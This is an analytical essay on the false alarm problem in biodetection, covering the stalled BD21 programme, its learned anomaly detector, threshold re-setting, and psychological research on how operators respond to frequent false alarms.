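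Officials told GAO they expected fewer false alarms because the algorithm would combine several sources of data, learn how particles normally behave at each site, and start follow-up measurements quickly and consistently. The first two could improve the ROC curve. For example, a rise in fluorescence on a dry, windy day in May is weaker evidence of an attack than the same rise on a still night in January. Quick follow-up would resolve a false alarm sooner but would not prevent it.

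A later version would compare sensors in different places. If the invented station had two detectors with independent errors, each giving one false alarm a day, both would give a false alarm on the same reading only about once in two years. Both would alarm in 81% of attacks. In practice the same pollen reaches both detectors, so their errors are not independent and false alarms would fall by less.

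GAO's main concern was that nobody had ever developed or used an anomaly detection algorithm to find biological agents in a civilian city. GAO thought it was too early to say whether BD21's algorithm would reduce false alarms. Officials from Homeland Security and the Defense Department told GAO that the available triggers often gave false positives and false negatives. No algorithm can detect an attack that the sensor did not register. Defense officials thought the capability could take years to develop, and the BD21 office agreed.

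The office planned to run the old built-in rules and the new algorithm on the same sensors in the same surroundings and compare their false alarm rates. GAO called this step necessary. The test would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the site, which a comparison between two cities could not do.

### What the algorithm learned from

The programme collected background readings outdoors in 12 jurisdictions during 2019. Developers then added simulated releases to some of these data, using a model of how the sensor would respond to an agent. They trained supervised algorithms on labelled examples of background alone and of background plus a release. They also trained unsupervised algorithms, which receive no labels and learn only which readings are usual. They set aside part of the data for testing.

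This is much the same workaround the DARPA panel proposed in 2005, and it has the same weakness. Testing a supervised algorithm on held-out data shows only how well it recognises other releases from the same simulation. If the simulated clouds rise more sharply than real ones, the measured detection rate will be wrong however many simulated releases the developers use.

The real background readings come from 12 places and cover each season at most once, so an algorithm trained on them cannot distinguish a typical pollen season from an unusual one. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which drew up criteria for judging whether BD21's technology was ready, said the sensor data had to be good and varied enough for the algorithm to work in a wide range of surroundings. GAO took this to mean that the programme had to cover all the relevant interferents, such as diesel fumes and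 dust, as well as changes in pollen, temperature and humidity.

Homeland Security guarded against one form of shift by tagging every reading with its place and time, so that developers would not build the final algorithm for one environment with background data from another. Experts also reviewed the data and removed readings taken during maintenance. This made the training data cleaner, but technicians will also service the detectors after installation, and the algorithm will then receive the kind of readings that the experts removed, so the software needs a signal that maintenance is under way.

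In November 2020 the programme decided to begin with indoor sites, where it expected the best results. Because indoor air can differ a lot from outdoor air, the programme started collecting new readings that month at two locations in the New York area. Many buildings were much emptier than usual because of the COVID-19 pandemic. People shed particles and stir up dust, so an algorithm trained on air from a nearly empty building might treat the return of crowds as an anomaly.

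The algorithm would keep learning after installation. When it flagged an anomaly, a human analyst would investigate, and the analyst's verdict would help train the supervised part of the software, which GAO's diagram labels a "virtual analyst".

Almost all of those verdicts would be "harmless". In ten years, the invented station would give its analyst about 3,650 false alarms and have less than a 1% chance of giving a real one. Retraining on these verdicts lowers the scores of whatever set off the alarms. That is useful if it was pollen, but it may also lower the scores of agents that resemble pollen, and there would be no verdicts from real attacks to correct this. The analyst also sees only the readings that the algorithm flags, so never labels an attack that it misses. Developers would have to include simulated releases in every round of retraining and measure the detection rate again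 each time.

### One false alarm a day

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expected BD21 to raise one false alarm a day at each location, which would only have matched the false alarm rate of the best outdoor triggers of 2005. BD21 could still have been a better detector if it caught thinner clouds at that false alarm rate, but the Commission's forecast doesn't include a detection rate.

The programme's comparison of this figure with BioWatch's daily filter collection would be fair only if alarms replaced the daily visits. GAO explains that this was the long-term plan, but that BD21 would at first keep collecting filters every day. The overlap made sense because the filters would independently check a new algorithm, but during that period responses to false alarms would add to the daily visits.

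Technicians collect filters on a schedule, whereas first responders have to answer an anomaly at an unpredictable hour and test for a dangerous pathogen. Suppose Homeland Security installed the 9,000 devices it hoped for, each at its own location, and each raised one false alarm a day that took two responders two hours. The responses would take 36,000 working hours a day, which would occupy 4,500 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. The Institute for Defense Analyses compared the options for BD21 in 2020 and warned that local authorities might find the foreseeable rate of false alerts unacceptable.

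As acting head of the office that ran both programmes, Rasicot told the Senate (*Testimony*, 2022) that local officials had "little-to-no tolerance for false alarms". He also said BioWatch had produced "zero false positives over the past decade". If that is right, BD21 would have replaced a system that almost never gave a false alarm with one that gave them daily.

The BioWatch claim is plausible but depends on the definition of a false positive. The decade it covers may include some of the five actionable results of 2012, which Homeland Security would not have called false positives if near neighbours caused them. The Commission wrote in 2021 that BioWatch had high numbers of false positives, but gave no count for recent years.

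Rasicot's figure also applies to the end of BioWatch's process, after laboratory confirmation, while BD21's daily false alarm would come at the start. A field test or laboratory analysis would rule out most of these false alarms before anyone handed out antibiotics, but responders would already have gone to the site.

### How BD21 stalled

BD21 was supposed to pass its next major review in April 2021, go through operational testing in 2024 and be ready for a production decision in early 2025. Homeland Security first moved the review to October 2021. That September, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, the department asked industry about redesigned sensors, including one that could at least tell bacteria, viruses, toxins and spores apart. The request suggests that officials no longer expected an algorithm alone to make up for the limitations of their existing sensors.

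In October 2021 the Commission urged Congress to terminate BD21 and give the research to the department's Science and Technology Directorate. In February 2022 Christopher Currie of GAO testified that false alarms were still a big problem, and that combining these technologies in train stations and at sporting events was very different from doing so in a laboratory or in war (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Addressing the Gaps in America's Biosecurity Preparedness*, 2023). GAO reported that, as of May 2022, the department had not yet acted on GAO's recommendation to assess the readiness of all of BD21's critical technologies, including how the whole system worked with the algorithm.

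The department's under secretary for management put BD21 on hold in June 2022, pending an assessment of its capabilities, as Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports. In July, Rasicot told the Senate that the programme was still in its analysis phase and that his office was re-examining what it needed from air detectors. Homeland Security does not appear to have announced a formal cancellation.

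BD21 stopped before operational testing, so the figure of one false alarm a day remains a forecast. After three years, the programme had not demonstrated a false alarm rate that the cities would accept, but the delay does not show that learned anomaly detection is unworkable in a city.

### Subway tests and a prize for algorithms

Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate has since returned to the problem. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reports that the directorate asked industry in May 2026 how AI could improve anomaly detection. It is also testing detectors in the New York subway, in boxes that usually hold about 16 technologies. Austin, Miami and Seattle are possible further sites. Their climates differ widely, so tests there could show how much a detector's error rates vary between cities. Wilkinson's report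 does not name BioWatch's successor or give error rates for the detectors being tested.

In September 2026 the directorate opened a prize competition for algorithms that find biological threats. According to *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), the US government's official listing, the prizes total $999,990 and the algorithms must detect "known, novel, and unknown" threats in environmental metagenomic data, which are genetic sequences from all the organisms in a sample. Sequencing normally takes hours, so such an algorithm would do the work of BioWatch's laboratory rather than BD21's sensors.

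*DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) describes the contest's three stages: a written proposal, a prototype, and a final blinded validation, in which entrants do not know the right answers. Entries must include a confidence score with each result. *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that eight entrants had reached the second stage by 17 November. Up to three will advance to the final stage, where the top prize is up to $450,000.

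Neither the official listing nor the November announcement gives a limit on false alarms, although the full rules may set one. A limit is especially important for this task. BioWatch's tests reacted to harmless relatives of a few known pathogens, but an algorithm that looks for unknown threats has to classify every unfamiliar sequence, including those from the many harmless organisms in soil and air that nobody has sequenced.

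The final validation can rank the entries, but it would need a very large number of samples to show that any of them is ready for use. If an algorithm raised no false alarms on 299 harmless samples, the organisers could say with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is at most 1%. BioWatch analyses about 600 filters a day, so a 1% rate would still mean about six false alarms a day. To show with the same confidence that an algorithm would raise at most one a year across the network, the organisers would need to test it on about 657,000 harmless samples without a false alarm.

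### Laboratory figures and field figures

Laboratory results for learned detectors are far easier to find than error rates from the field, and the two are hard to compare. The ion mobility classifier reached an accuracy of 0.98 on three compounds in a laboratory. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of clean-air readings, it would produce about 14 false alarms a day at the invented station. The BD21 forecast was one false alarm a day at each location. The manufacturer of the CB SIGMA sensors claims that a network of four produces less than one a month in a city.

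These figures differ by a factor of more than 400, but they are too different in kind to show how the products compare. The first is a hypothetical rate based on the classifier's accuracy on chosen samples, the second is a forecast for an unfinished algorithm, and the third is a sales claim. None comes with a detection rate measured at the same threshold in the same air.

Public demonstrations provide little evidence about false alarm rates. The Commission said that DARPA successfully demonstrated its SIGMA+ sensors at the Indianapolis 500 motor race in 2019, and urged Homeland Security to consider using the same or similar technology outdoors. Even if the sensors had run for two weeks without a false alarm, that would only support a claim that they produce no more than one false alarm every five days at that place and time of year.

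The New York tests could provide much better evidence. For each detector, the directorate would need to publish the hours of operation in each season, the threshold, the number and causes of false alarms, and the detection rate for a harmless simulant at that threshold. A buyer could then compare these figures with the manufacturer's laboratory figures to see how much worse the detector performed in the field.

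### Re-setting the threshold after installation

An owner can notice many shifts by counting false alarms, but this is slow when alarms are rare. At one false alarm a day, the station averages seven a week. If alarms were independent, chance alone would produce 14 or more in only about one week in 80, so the owner would usually notice a doubling of the rate within a few weeks. At one false alarm a month, noticing the same doubling could take a year.

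Counting readings above a lower warning level is faster. In clean air, the station's readings score above 2 about 16 times a day. If pollen raised every score by 1, the daily count would rise to about 114. If a weakening lamp lowered every score by 1, the count would fall to about 1. Successive readings share the same air, so the count varies more than it would if they were independent, but either change would still be obvious within days.

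An unusually low alarm count needs investigation as much as a high one, because an unplugged detector gives no false alarms. The Commission cites a 2021 finding by Homeland Security's inspector general that unplugged equipment and security breaches had disrupted detection in 34 of 35 BioWatch jurisdictions.

A fault that affects only the response to an agent will not show up in clean-air readings. To find one, the owner can release the same small amount of harmless simulant at the inlet every week and record the score. Averaging four scores cuts the random variation to about half that of a single score, so a drop in the response of one single-score standard deviation would start to stand out after about a month.

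Once the owner knows that the background has shifted, the simplest correction is to choose a new threshold from recent clean readings. For one false alarm a day, this is the score that one reading in 720 exceeds. The owner has to decide how far back to look:

- One day provides 720 readings, of which about one exceeds the threshold, so the new setting would be little better than a guess.
- Thirty days provide 21,600 readings, of which about 30 exceed it. Chance would then put the false alarm frequency off by about 18%, and more if the alarms come in clusters.
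- A year gives a steadier figure but mixes the seasons, so the station would have too many false alarms in spring and too high a threshold in winter.

A month is a reasonable compromise for pollen, and the owner can add readings from the same month in earlier years.

Software can do all this automatically, but it then keeps the false alarm rate steady while the detection rate changes without anyone noticing. With the generator beside the inlet, automatic re-setting would bring false alarms back to one a day, but the detector would catch 7% of attacks. The software should therefore estimate the detection rate after every change to the threshold and require a person to approve any large change.

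Holding the false alarm rate constant is also the wrong aim when the air becomes more variable. An owner who considers one false alarm a day best at the original site is implicitly using a cost ratio of 6.8 million. With the same ratio at the more variable site, the best threshold gives about 2.4 false alarms a day and detects 56% of attacks, compared with 44% at one a day. Because the detector performs worse there, the best threshold allows both more false alarms and more misses than at the original site.

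### When a detector adapts to a slow release

Homeland Security was interested in machine learning for BD21 partly because the algorithms could adapt over time to different background air. Officials told GAO that, in theory, the algorithms would learn to recognise and ignore harmless particles such as pollen and dust.

An algorithm that adapts without labels cannot distinguish harmless gradual changes from dangerous ones. It compares each new reading with a baseline calculated from recent ones. If agent enters the air slowly, or contamination lingers, the agent becomes part of the baseline, and later readings look normal. The adaptation that stops the alarms in pollen season can therefore also prevent an alarm during a slow release. Retraining on analysts' verdicts carries a similar risk if an analyst wrongly dismisses the first alarms.

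One safeguard is to keep a second, fixed baseline from a period when other tests found no agent, and to compare new readings with both baselines. The adapting baseline is better at finding sudden changes, while the fixed one can reveal a slow rise. An owner can also limit how far the adapting baseline may move before someone must investigate.

Filters provide a more independent check. A filter that collects air all day gathers about the same amount of agent whether the agent arrives in ten minutes or over many hours, provided the agent does not decay. Under BD21's early plan to collect filters daily, the programme could have kept each day's readings out of the baseline until the laboratory had found that day's filter clean. With BioWatch's timetable, the baseline would lag by about two days. The check would work only for agents the laboratory tests for.

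The fixed baseline will cause false alarms of its own whenever the ordinary air has changed. In the station's pollen season, it would cause 17 a day. An alarm from that baseline alone is therefore a better reason to test a filter early than to close a building.

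## How operators respond to alarms that are often false

The threshold calculations for the invented station assume that people respond to every alarm. At a cost ratio of one million, the best threshold gives 76 false alarms a year, and only one alarm in 96,000 is real. If staff stop responding after the first few dozen alarms, the detector no longer protects anyone, even with the best threshold.

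After false alarms, people may respond to later alarms more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. It appears regularly in laboratory experiments but much less consistently among air traffic controllers and people who live with tornado warnings. The difference seems to depend partly on whether people have another way to check the alarm.

### Trust, compliance and reliance

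Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that the detector is usually right, while compliance and reliance are behaviours. An operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds, and relies on the detector by taking no precautions while it is silent. An operator's behaviour may not match their trust in the detector. A soldier who is sure an alarm is false may still put on a mask because an officer orders it, and one who trusts the alarm may be too busy to respond.

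Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, credit the distinction between compliance and reliance to the psychologist Meyer. In Meyer's account, compliance depends on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, and reliance depends on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. False alarms mainly lower the positive predictive value and so should damage compliance, while misses mainly lower the negative predictive value and so should damage reliance.

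Staff at the station would hear hundreds of false alarms within a few years and would probably never experience a miss, because there would probably be no attack. If Meyer is right, their compliance would fall while their reliance stayed high. If false alarms damage reliance too, the main effect would be on soldiers. A soldier who no longer trusts the detector to warn of an attack may keep a protective suit on in the heat even when the detector is silent.

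### Cancelled shocks and cockpit alarms

In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), the experimenter cancelled an electric shock that volunteers were expecting, to see how they would react to a second, similar threat. In one procedure, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was the key to how fear and protective behaviour are related, so the next experiment limited the time for deciding. If people react to a gas alarm in the same way, most of those who put on a mask will do so when the horn first sounds, before anyone can confirm the alarm.

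Later experiments presented each person with many alarms, so researchers could measure how often people responded. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that combined attention and hand control, and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

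Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy on a tracking task and for quick responses to warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow when only 25% were. When the share of true warnings was moderate to low, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow.

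Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to optimal for the payoffs in the experiment. Delaying a response made sense because most warnings were false and participants also earned money from the tracking task. The same delay could be disastrous with a chemical detector, because masks help only if people put them on within a few minutes.

People also respond to warnings they should ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, where Meyer first suggested separating compliance from reliance, participants kept responding throughout the experiment to warnings that carried no information. Such warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that the cry-wolf effect was weaker when listeners perceived spoken alarms as urgent. A short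 experiment cannot show whether an urgent voice would still help after a year of false alarms.

### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested Meyer's prediction with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the student had to report each of these failures. Three groups had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure, and a fourth had no aid.

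The last column of the table shows how well the students themselves could tell failures from normal readings, with higher values being better. It is in standard deviations, like the gap of 4.27 between the station's two score distributions.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Students' ability to detect failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 |
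| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 |

Students using an aid that gave false alarms did worse than those using one that missed failures, and worse than those with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but they also agreed with 35% of the false ones, perhaps because the gauge was too hard to check reliably.

The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so these students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Instead, their tracking was worse than that of students with the perfect aid even before any alarm sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses appear to reduce only reliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens,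 Dixon and colleagues, recorded where people looked while flying a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues report that there too, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the system gauges.

The result on reliance may not apply to a detector that almost never sounds an alarm. The aid prone to false alarms sounded one in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who expects an alarm that often and that soon has good reason to look at the gauge early, but staff at the station would not. Each group also had only about eight students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

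Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite recommendation in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. They concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. Student pilots steered while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course, helped by an alert that was right only about 75% of the time. In the first experiment, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms in each block of 80 aircraft. In the second, which used a lower threshold, it made four misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately.

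Calculating the predictive values helps reconcile the two studies. In the experiments with pilots, lowering the threshold reduced the share of alerts that were true only slightly, from 78% to 72%. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of alarms were true with the aid prone to false alarms, compared with 100% with the aid prone to misses. A modest increase in false alarms may therefore be worth accepting even when a large one is not. Any plausible alarm for a rare attack would have a predictive value far below even 56%.

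Other work has not settled whether false alarms damage reliance, though the evidence that they reduce compliance is much stronger. In an experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms damaged reliance, and they cite earlier studies on both sides. People may distrust an aid that gives many false alarms because they prefer one that sounds an alarm about as readily as they would. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, looked for this preference in a simulated baggage screening task and did not find it.

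### When operators can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers, catching 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 40% of the good ones. The experimenters varied how many containers were bad to produce predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Participants practised on 100 containers and were then told the exact numbers of true and false alarms. They earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of error.

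In the first experiment, participants had five seconds to decide whether to send a container back, and no way to check the alarm. When 10% of alarms were true, participants responded to about 16% of all alarms by the second half of the experiment. When 70% or 90% were true, they responded to nearly all. Few individuals behaved like the average, which looked much like probability matching. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

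The second experiment, with 80 new participants, let them check alarms by opening a menu and waiting for an image, which took about eight seconds. The image was always right, but participants could not work on their other task while they used it. Non-response almost disappeared. Of the 32 participants whose alarms had the two lowest predictive values, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block. Most participants checked nearly every alarm, even when nine out of ten turned out to be false.

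Participants made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on only 87% when 90% were true. When most alarms were true, participants often responded without checking and so acted on the false ones.

In the third experiment, lengthening the check from about eight seconds to about 14 made little difference, and only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth experiment added another task to do at the same time, and this extra workload did change the cry-wolf effect. That fits earlier work by Bliss and Dunn, which Manzey and colleagues cite as evidence that a heavier workload can greatly strengthen the effect.

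The checks took time from the other task. Participants whose alarms had low or medium predictive values completed about 61 orders for chemicals per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues describe some of this checking as "over-checking", because misses and false alarms carried the same penalty. The same caution would make more sense in detecting attacks, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

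The check in these experiments was quick and never wrong, unlike the M256 kit that soldiers used in the Gulf or BioWatch's laboratory tests. Offering a slow check may keep people from ignoring the alarm, but anyone who waits for the result before putting on a mask is unprotected in the meantime. Delaying antibiotics by several hours does much less harm.

People who have no official way to check an alarm may improvise one. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, published in Nautilus, describes a woman who feared that her farmhouse would be swept away as a siren sounded for more than 40 minutes. A passing driver who had seen a Facebook post told her the alarm was false, but she was not sure whether to believe him until a sheriff confirmed it. A crew had set off the siren by accident, and seven more false alarms followed. Improvised checks are risky in a chemical attack, because seeing no harm a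 few streets away is weak evidence that the alarm is false.

### Air traffic controllers

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft coming too close together. About 45% were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the controllers there still responded to true alerts, and no more slowly than controllers elsewhere. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

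Controllers could see the aircraft on radar, so an alert was never their only evidence. They were also experts who routinely dealt with real conflicts. An owner should want such people to respond to few false alerts, as long as they still respond to real ones. An unanswered alert is therefore not always a sign of lost trust.

This study therefore supports the plant experiments more than it contradicts them. People who can judge each alarm for themselves appear to tolerate many false ones. Someone standing beside an M8A1 could not do this, because they could not see nerve agent or tell from the horn what had set it off.

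### Weather warnings

LeClerc and Joslyn found a cry-wolf effect with weather forecasts (Insurance Journal, *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015). They asked 354 students to manage a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving a road unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students received advice on when to salt. In one version, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68%). Students given the second version followed the advice less, trusted it less and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn describe the effect as moderate.

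The students would have done well to follow the advice in both versions, because salting pays whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20% and at least 32% of the recommendations were correct. A student who followed every recommendation would have spent $11,000 more on salt in the second version but avoided two more penalties, worth $10,000 in total. The advice was therefore almost equally valuable in both versions if followed, so most of the difference in earnings must have come from how students responded to it.

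Telling students the probability of frost improved both compliance and decisions more than reducing the false alarms did. A probability that is high enough to act on helps people weigh an alarm. It is less clear how commuters would react if a station announced that its alarm had a one in 96,000 chance of being real, even though the owner would be right to want them to leave.

Field studies of tornado warnings have had differing results. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes since 1986 had caused more deaths and injuries where the local false alarm ratio was higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier findings as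 mixed, but found a statistically significant false alarm effect in how people responded to a series of tornadoes between 2007 and 2010.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false tornado warnings made residents of the southeastern United States less likely to take protective action. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took such action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the local false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

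Lim and colleagues raise a difficulty for the cry-wolf explanation of the casualty figures. If residents do not know how often local warnings are false, it is hard to see how a high false-alarm ratio could make them complacent. Areas with many false alarms may instead have more casualties because their tornadoes are harder to forecast and therefore more dangerous, although a statistical model can partly adjust for such differences. However, surveys of what people do or would do are weaker evidence than counts of the dead and injured. In both kinds of study, researchers cannot randomly assign towns to receive more false alarms.

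There is less research on other hazards. Barnes's Denver case study, *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, notes that few studies have documented the effects of false alarms, although most people assume they reduce response. *Reconsidering the "Conventional Wisdom"*, a survey about several kinds of weather emergency, found data suggesting there was no cry-wolf effect. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) nevertheless advises that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

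The weather studies probably understate the problem for chemical detectors. People under a tornado warning can look at the sky or a radar map, and real tornadoes in neighbouring counties remind them that the threat exists. Sheltering for half an hour also causes little disruption. A resident may reasonably conclude after a false tornado warning that the storm only just missed, whereas the usual explanation for a false nerve agent alarm is truck exhaust.

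### Sorting alerts that are 96% false

Alarms in computer security have predictive values closer to those of a chemical or biological detector. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, cites estimates that up to 99% of alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for signs of an attack, are false. Participants in the study acted as junior analysts and sorted 50 alerts about users who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. One group's set contained 25 malicious alerts and the other's contained two. The analysis covered 51 people.

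| | 50% of alerts false | 96% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious alerts in the set | 25 | 2 |
| Share of malicious alerts caught | About 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Time taken | 39% less | – |

The group with fewer false alarms also had a higher share of real attacks among the alerts it passed on to a senior analyst. The two groups dismissed harmless alerts about equally well.

Roden suggests that too many alarms may make analysts better at spotting attacks, because they learn what normal activity looks like, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Participants whose alerts were 96% false alarms had only two malicious alerts to find, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious. A smaller share of the alerts this group passed on were real attacks, largely because the group had 48 harmless alerts to misjudge rather than 25. Most participants were students with little security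 experience.

More importantly, the task required a decision on every alert, so nobody could stop responding. The result applies best to a reviewer whose whole job is to examine alarms, such as the analyst planned for BD21 or a laboratory scientist looking at BioWatch results. It gives little evidence of how a station manager with other work to do would respond.

Even a dedicated reviewer may do badly when true cases are very rare. Roden describes an earlier study by Sawyer in which people looking for malicious emails were slowest and least accurate when these were rarest. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It differs from the cry-wolf effect because people examine each item but fail to recognise the rare one that matters. A reviewer who has dismissed 3,650 harmless anomalies in ten years could look carefully at a real attack and still dismiss it.

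### Is it a mistake to answer only some alarms?

Probability matching looks irrational if operators can't tell one alarm from another. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. An operator who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. One who responds to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because they respond mostly to false alarms and miss most of the true ones.

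| Share of alarms that are true | Correct decisions with the better all-or-none strategy | Correct decisions with matching | True alarms answered with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% |

The last row uses the M8A1's predictive value if ten of 2,000 alarms in the Gulf War had been real. An operator who matched probabilities would be right 99% of the time but would respond to only one real alarm in 200. At the station, where one alarm in 96,000 is real, an operator who matched probabilities would be indistinguishable from one who ignored the detector.

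Counting correct decisions is the wrong way to judge responses to alarms when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is a million times worse, every alarm at the station's best threshold is worth responding to. Ignoring them all would maximise the number of correct decisions but make the detector useless. Manzey and colleagues similarly note that ignoring unreliable alarms is rational only if misses do not have dramatically worse consequences than false alarms.

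Still, one good reason to answer only some alarms is that they are rarely identical in practice. A soldier who ignores the horn when a truck is idling beside the detector, but puts on a mask when it sounds during shelling, may be answering the right alarms. The students Dixon and colleagues tested were selective in this way, agreeing with 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones.

Another reason to answer only some alarms is that each additional response can disrupt other work more than the last. A response team that can handle one alarm a week without neglecting its other duties might sensibly answer the first and skip the second. In the first plant experiment, participants whose alarms had low predictive values ignored many of them and completed more of their other work. An operator may also answer an occasional alarm to check whether the detector has improved, which is useful if its error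 rates change.

None of these reasons explains all the matching in the plant experiment, because the alarms there looked alike, participants knew the error rates, and responding took only two mouse clicks. Manzey and colleagues suggest that participants were reluctant simply to ignore an alarm, so they settled on a compromise. To tell whether operators are making a mistake or using their attention sensibly, an organisation can compare the alarms they answer with those they skip. If the answered alarms are no more likely to be real, answering only some alarms wastes effort and leaves people unprotected. An organisation that has never had a real alarm has to use test releases or drills for this comparison.

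### From students to detector operators

Most of these experiments tested students, who heard dozens of alarms in an hour and risked a few dollars or course credits. The lowest predictive value in the plant experiments was 10%. Nobody has run an experiment with a predictive value of one in 96,000, because a participant would have to hear 96,000 alarms, on average, for one to signal a real attack. The direction of the laboratory results probably holds at such low values, but we cannot extrapolate the exact response rates.

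The absence of true alarms may matter more than the number of false ones. A study participant whose alarms are true 25% of the time sees the system succeed every few minutes. If a station detects 90% of attacks and one happens every 1,000 years, someone who works there for 30 years has less than a 3% chance of ever hearing a real alarm. This person can learn from experience only that the alarm is false. That lesson would be accurate but would still lead to the wrong decision, because the experience includes no information about how much harm a missed attack would do.

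Higher stakes, however, should make operators more likely to respond, because people who believe an alarm could mean nerve gas have a far stronger motive than a student who may lose two points. Still, some soldiers in the Gulf War switched their M8A1 alarms off. The evidence for this comes from recollections and general statements, and nobody appears to have recorded what share of alarms soldiers answered or how that share changed.

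BioWatch gives a more encouraging example. None of its dozens of earlier positive results had come from an attack, yet officials in Denver spent hours investigating the one at the 2008 Democratic convention. They had other evidence to consult and the time to do so, and officials are unlikely to ignore an alarm at a national political convention. They behaved much like the plant participants who could check an alarm, but their response gives little indication of how a transport manager would react to the fortieth alarm of the year at an ordinary station.

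Operators also differ from experimental subjects in their training and orders. Soldiers practise putting on masks until it takes seconds, and a standing order can require them to do so at every alarm. Such an order can keep them complying after they stop trusting the alarm, at least while someone enforces it. Most of the experiments let participants decide for themselves how to respond, so the results are more relevant to commuters, who also have that choice and have no training.

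The aids in these experiments had fixed error rates, which participants in the plant experiments knew. A learned detector that developers retrain every few months may become better or worse without any visible change. Operators would then react to the error rates they remember, and might ignore an improved detector or trust one that had deteriorated.

### Whether trust comes back

Researchers know much less about how to restore trust than about how it is lost. Breznitz devotes a chapter to attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm. This could plausibly work for detectors, because soldiers who learn that a flat battery caused an alarm, and that someone has replaced the battery, have a reason to treat the next alarm as new evidence. The explanation is less reassuring if the cause is permanent, such as a harmless bacterium in the local soil.

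In the plant experiments, giving people a way to check alarms almost eliminated non-response, but these were new participants who had never used the alarm without a check. The experiments therefore did not test whether people who have heard many false alarms respond more often once the detector improves. To measure that recovery, an experimenter would have to expose people to many false alarms, improve the detector, and then count how many alarms pass before they respond as often as people who had the better detector from the start.

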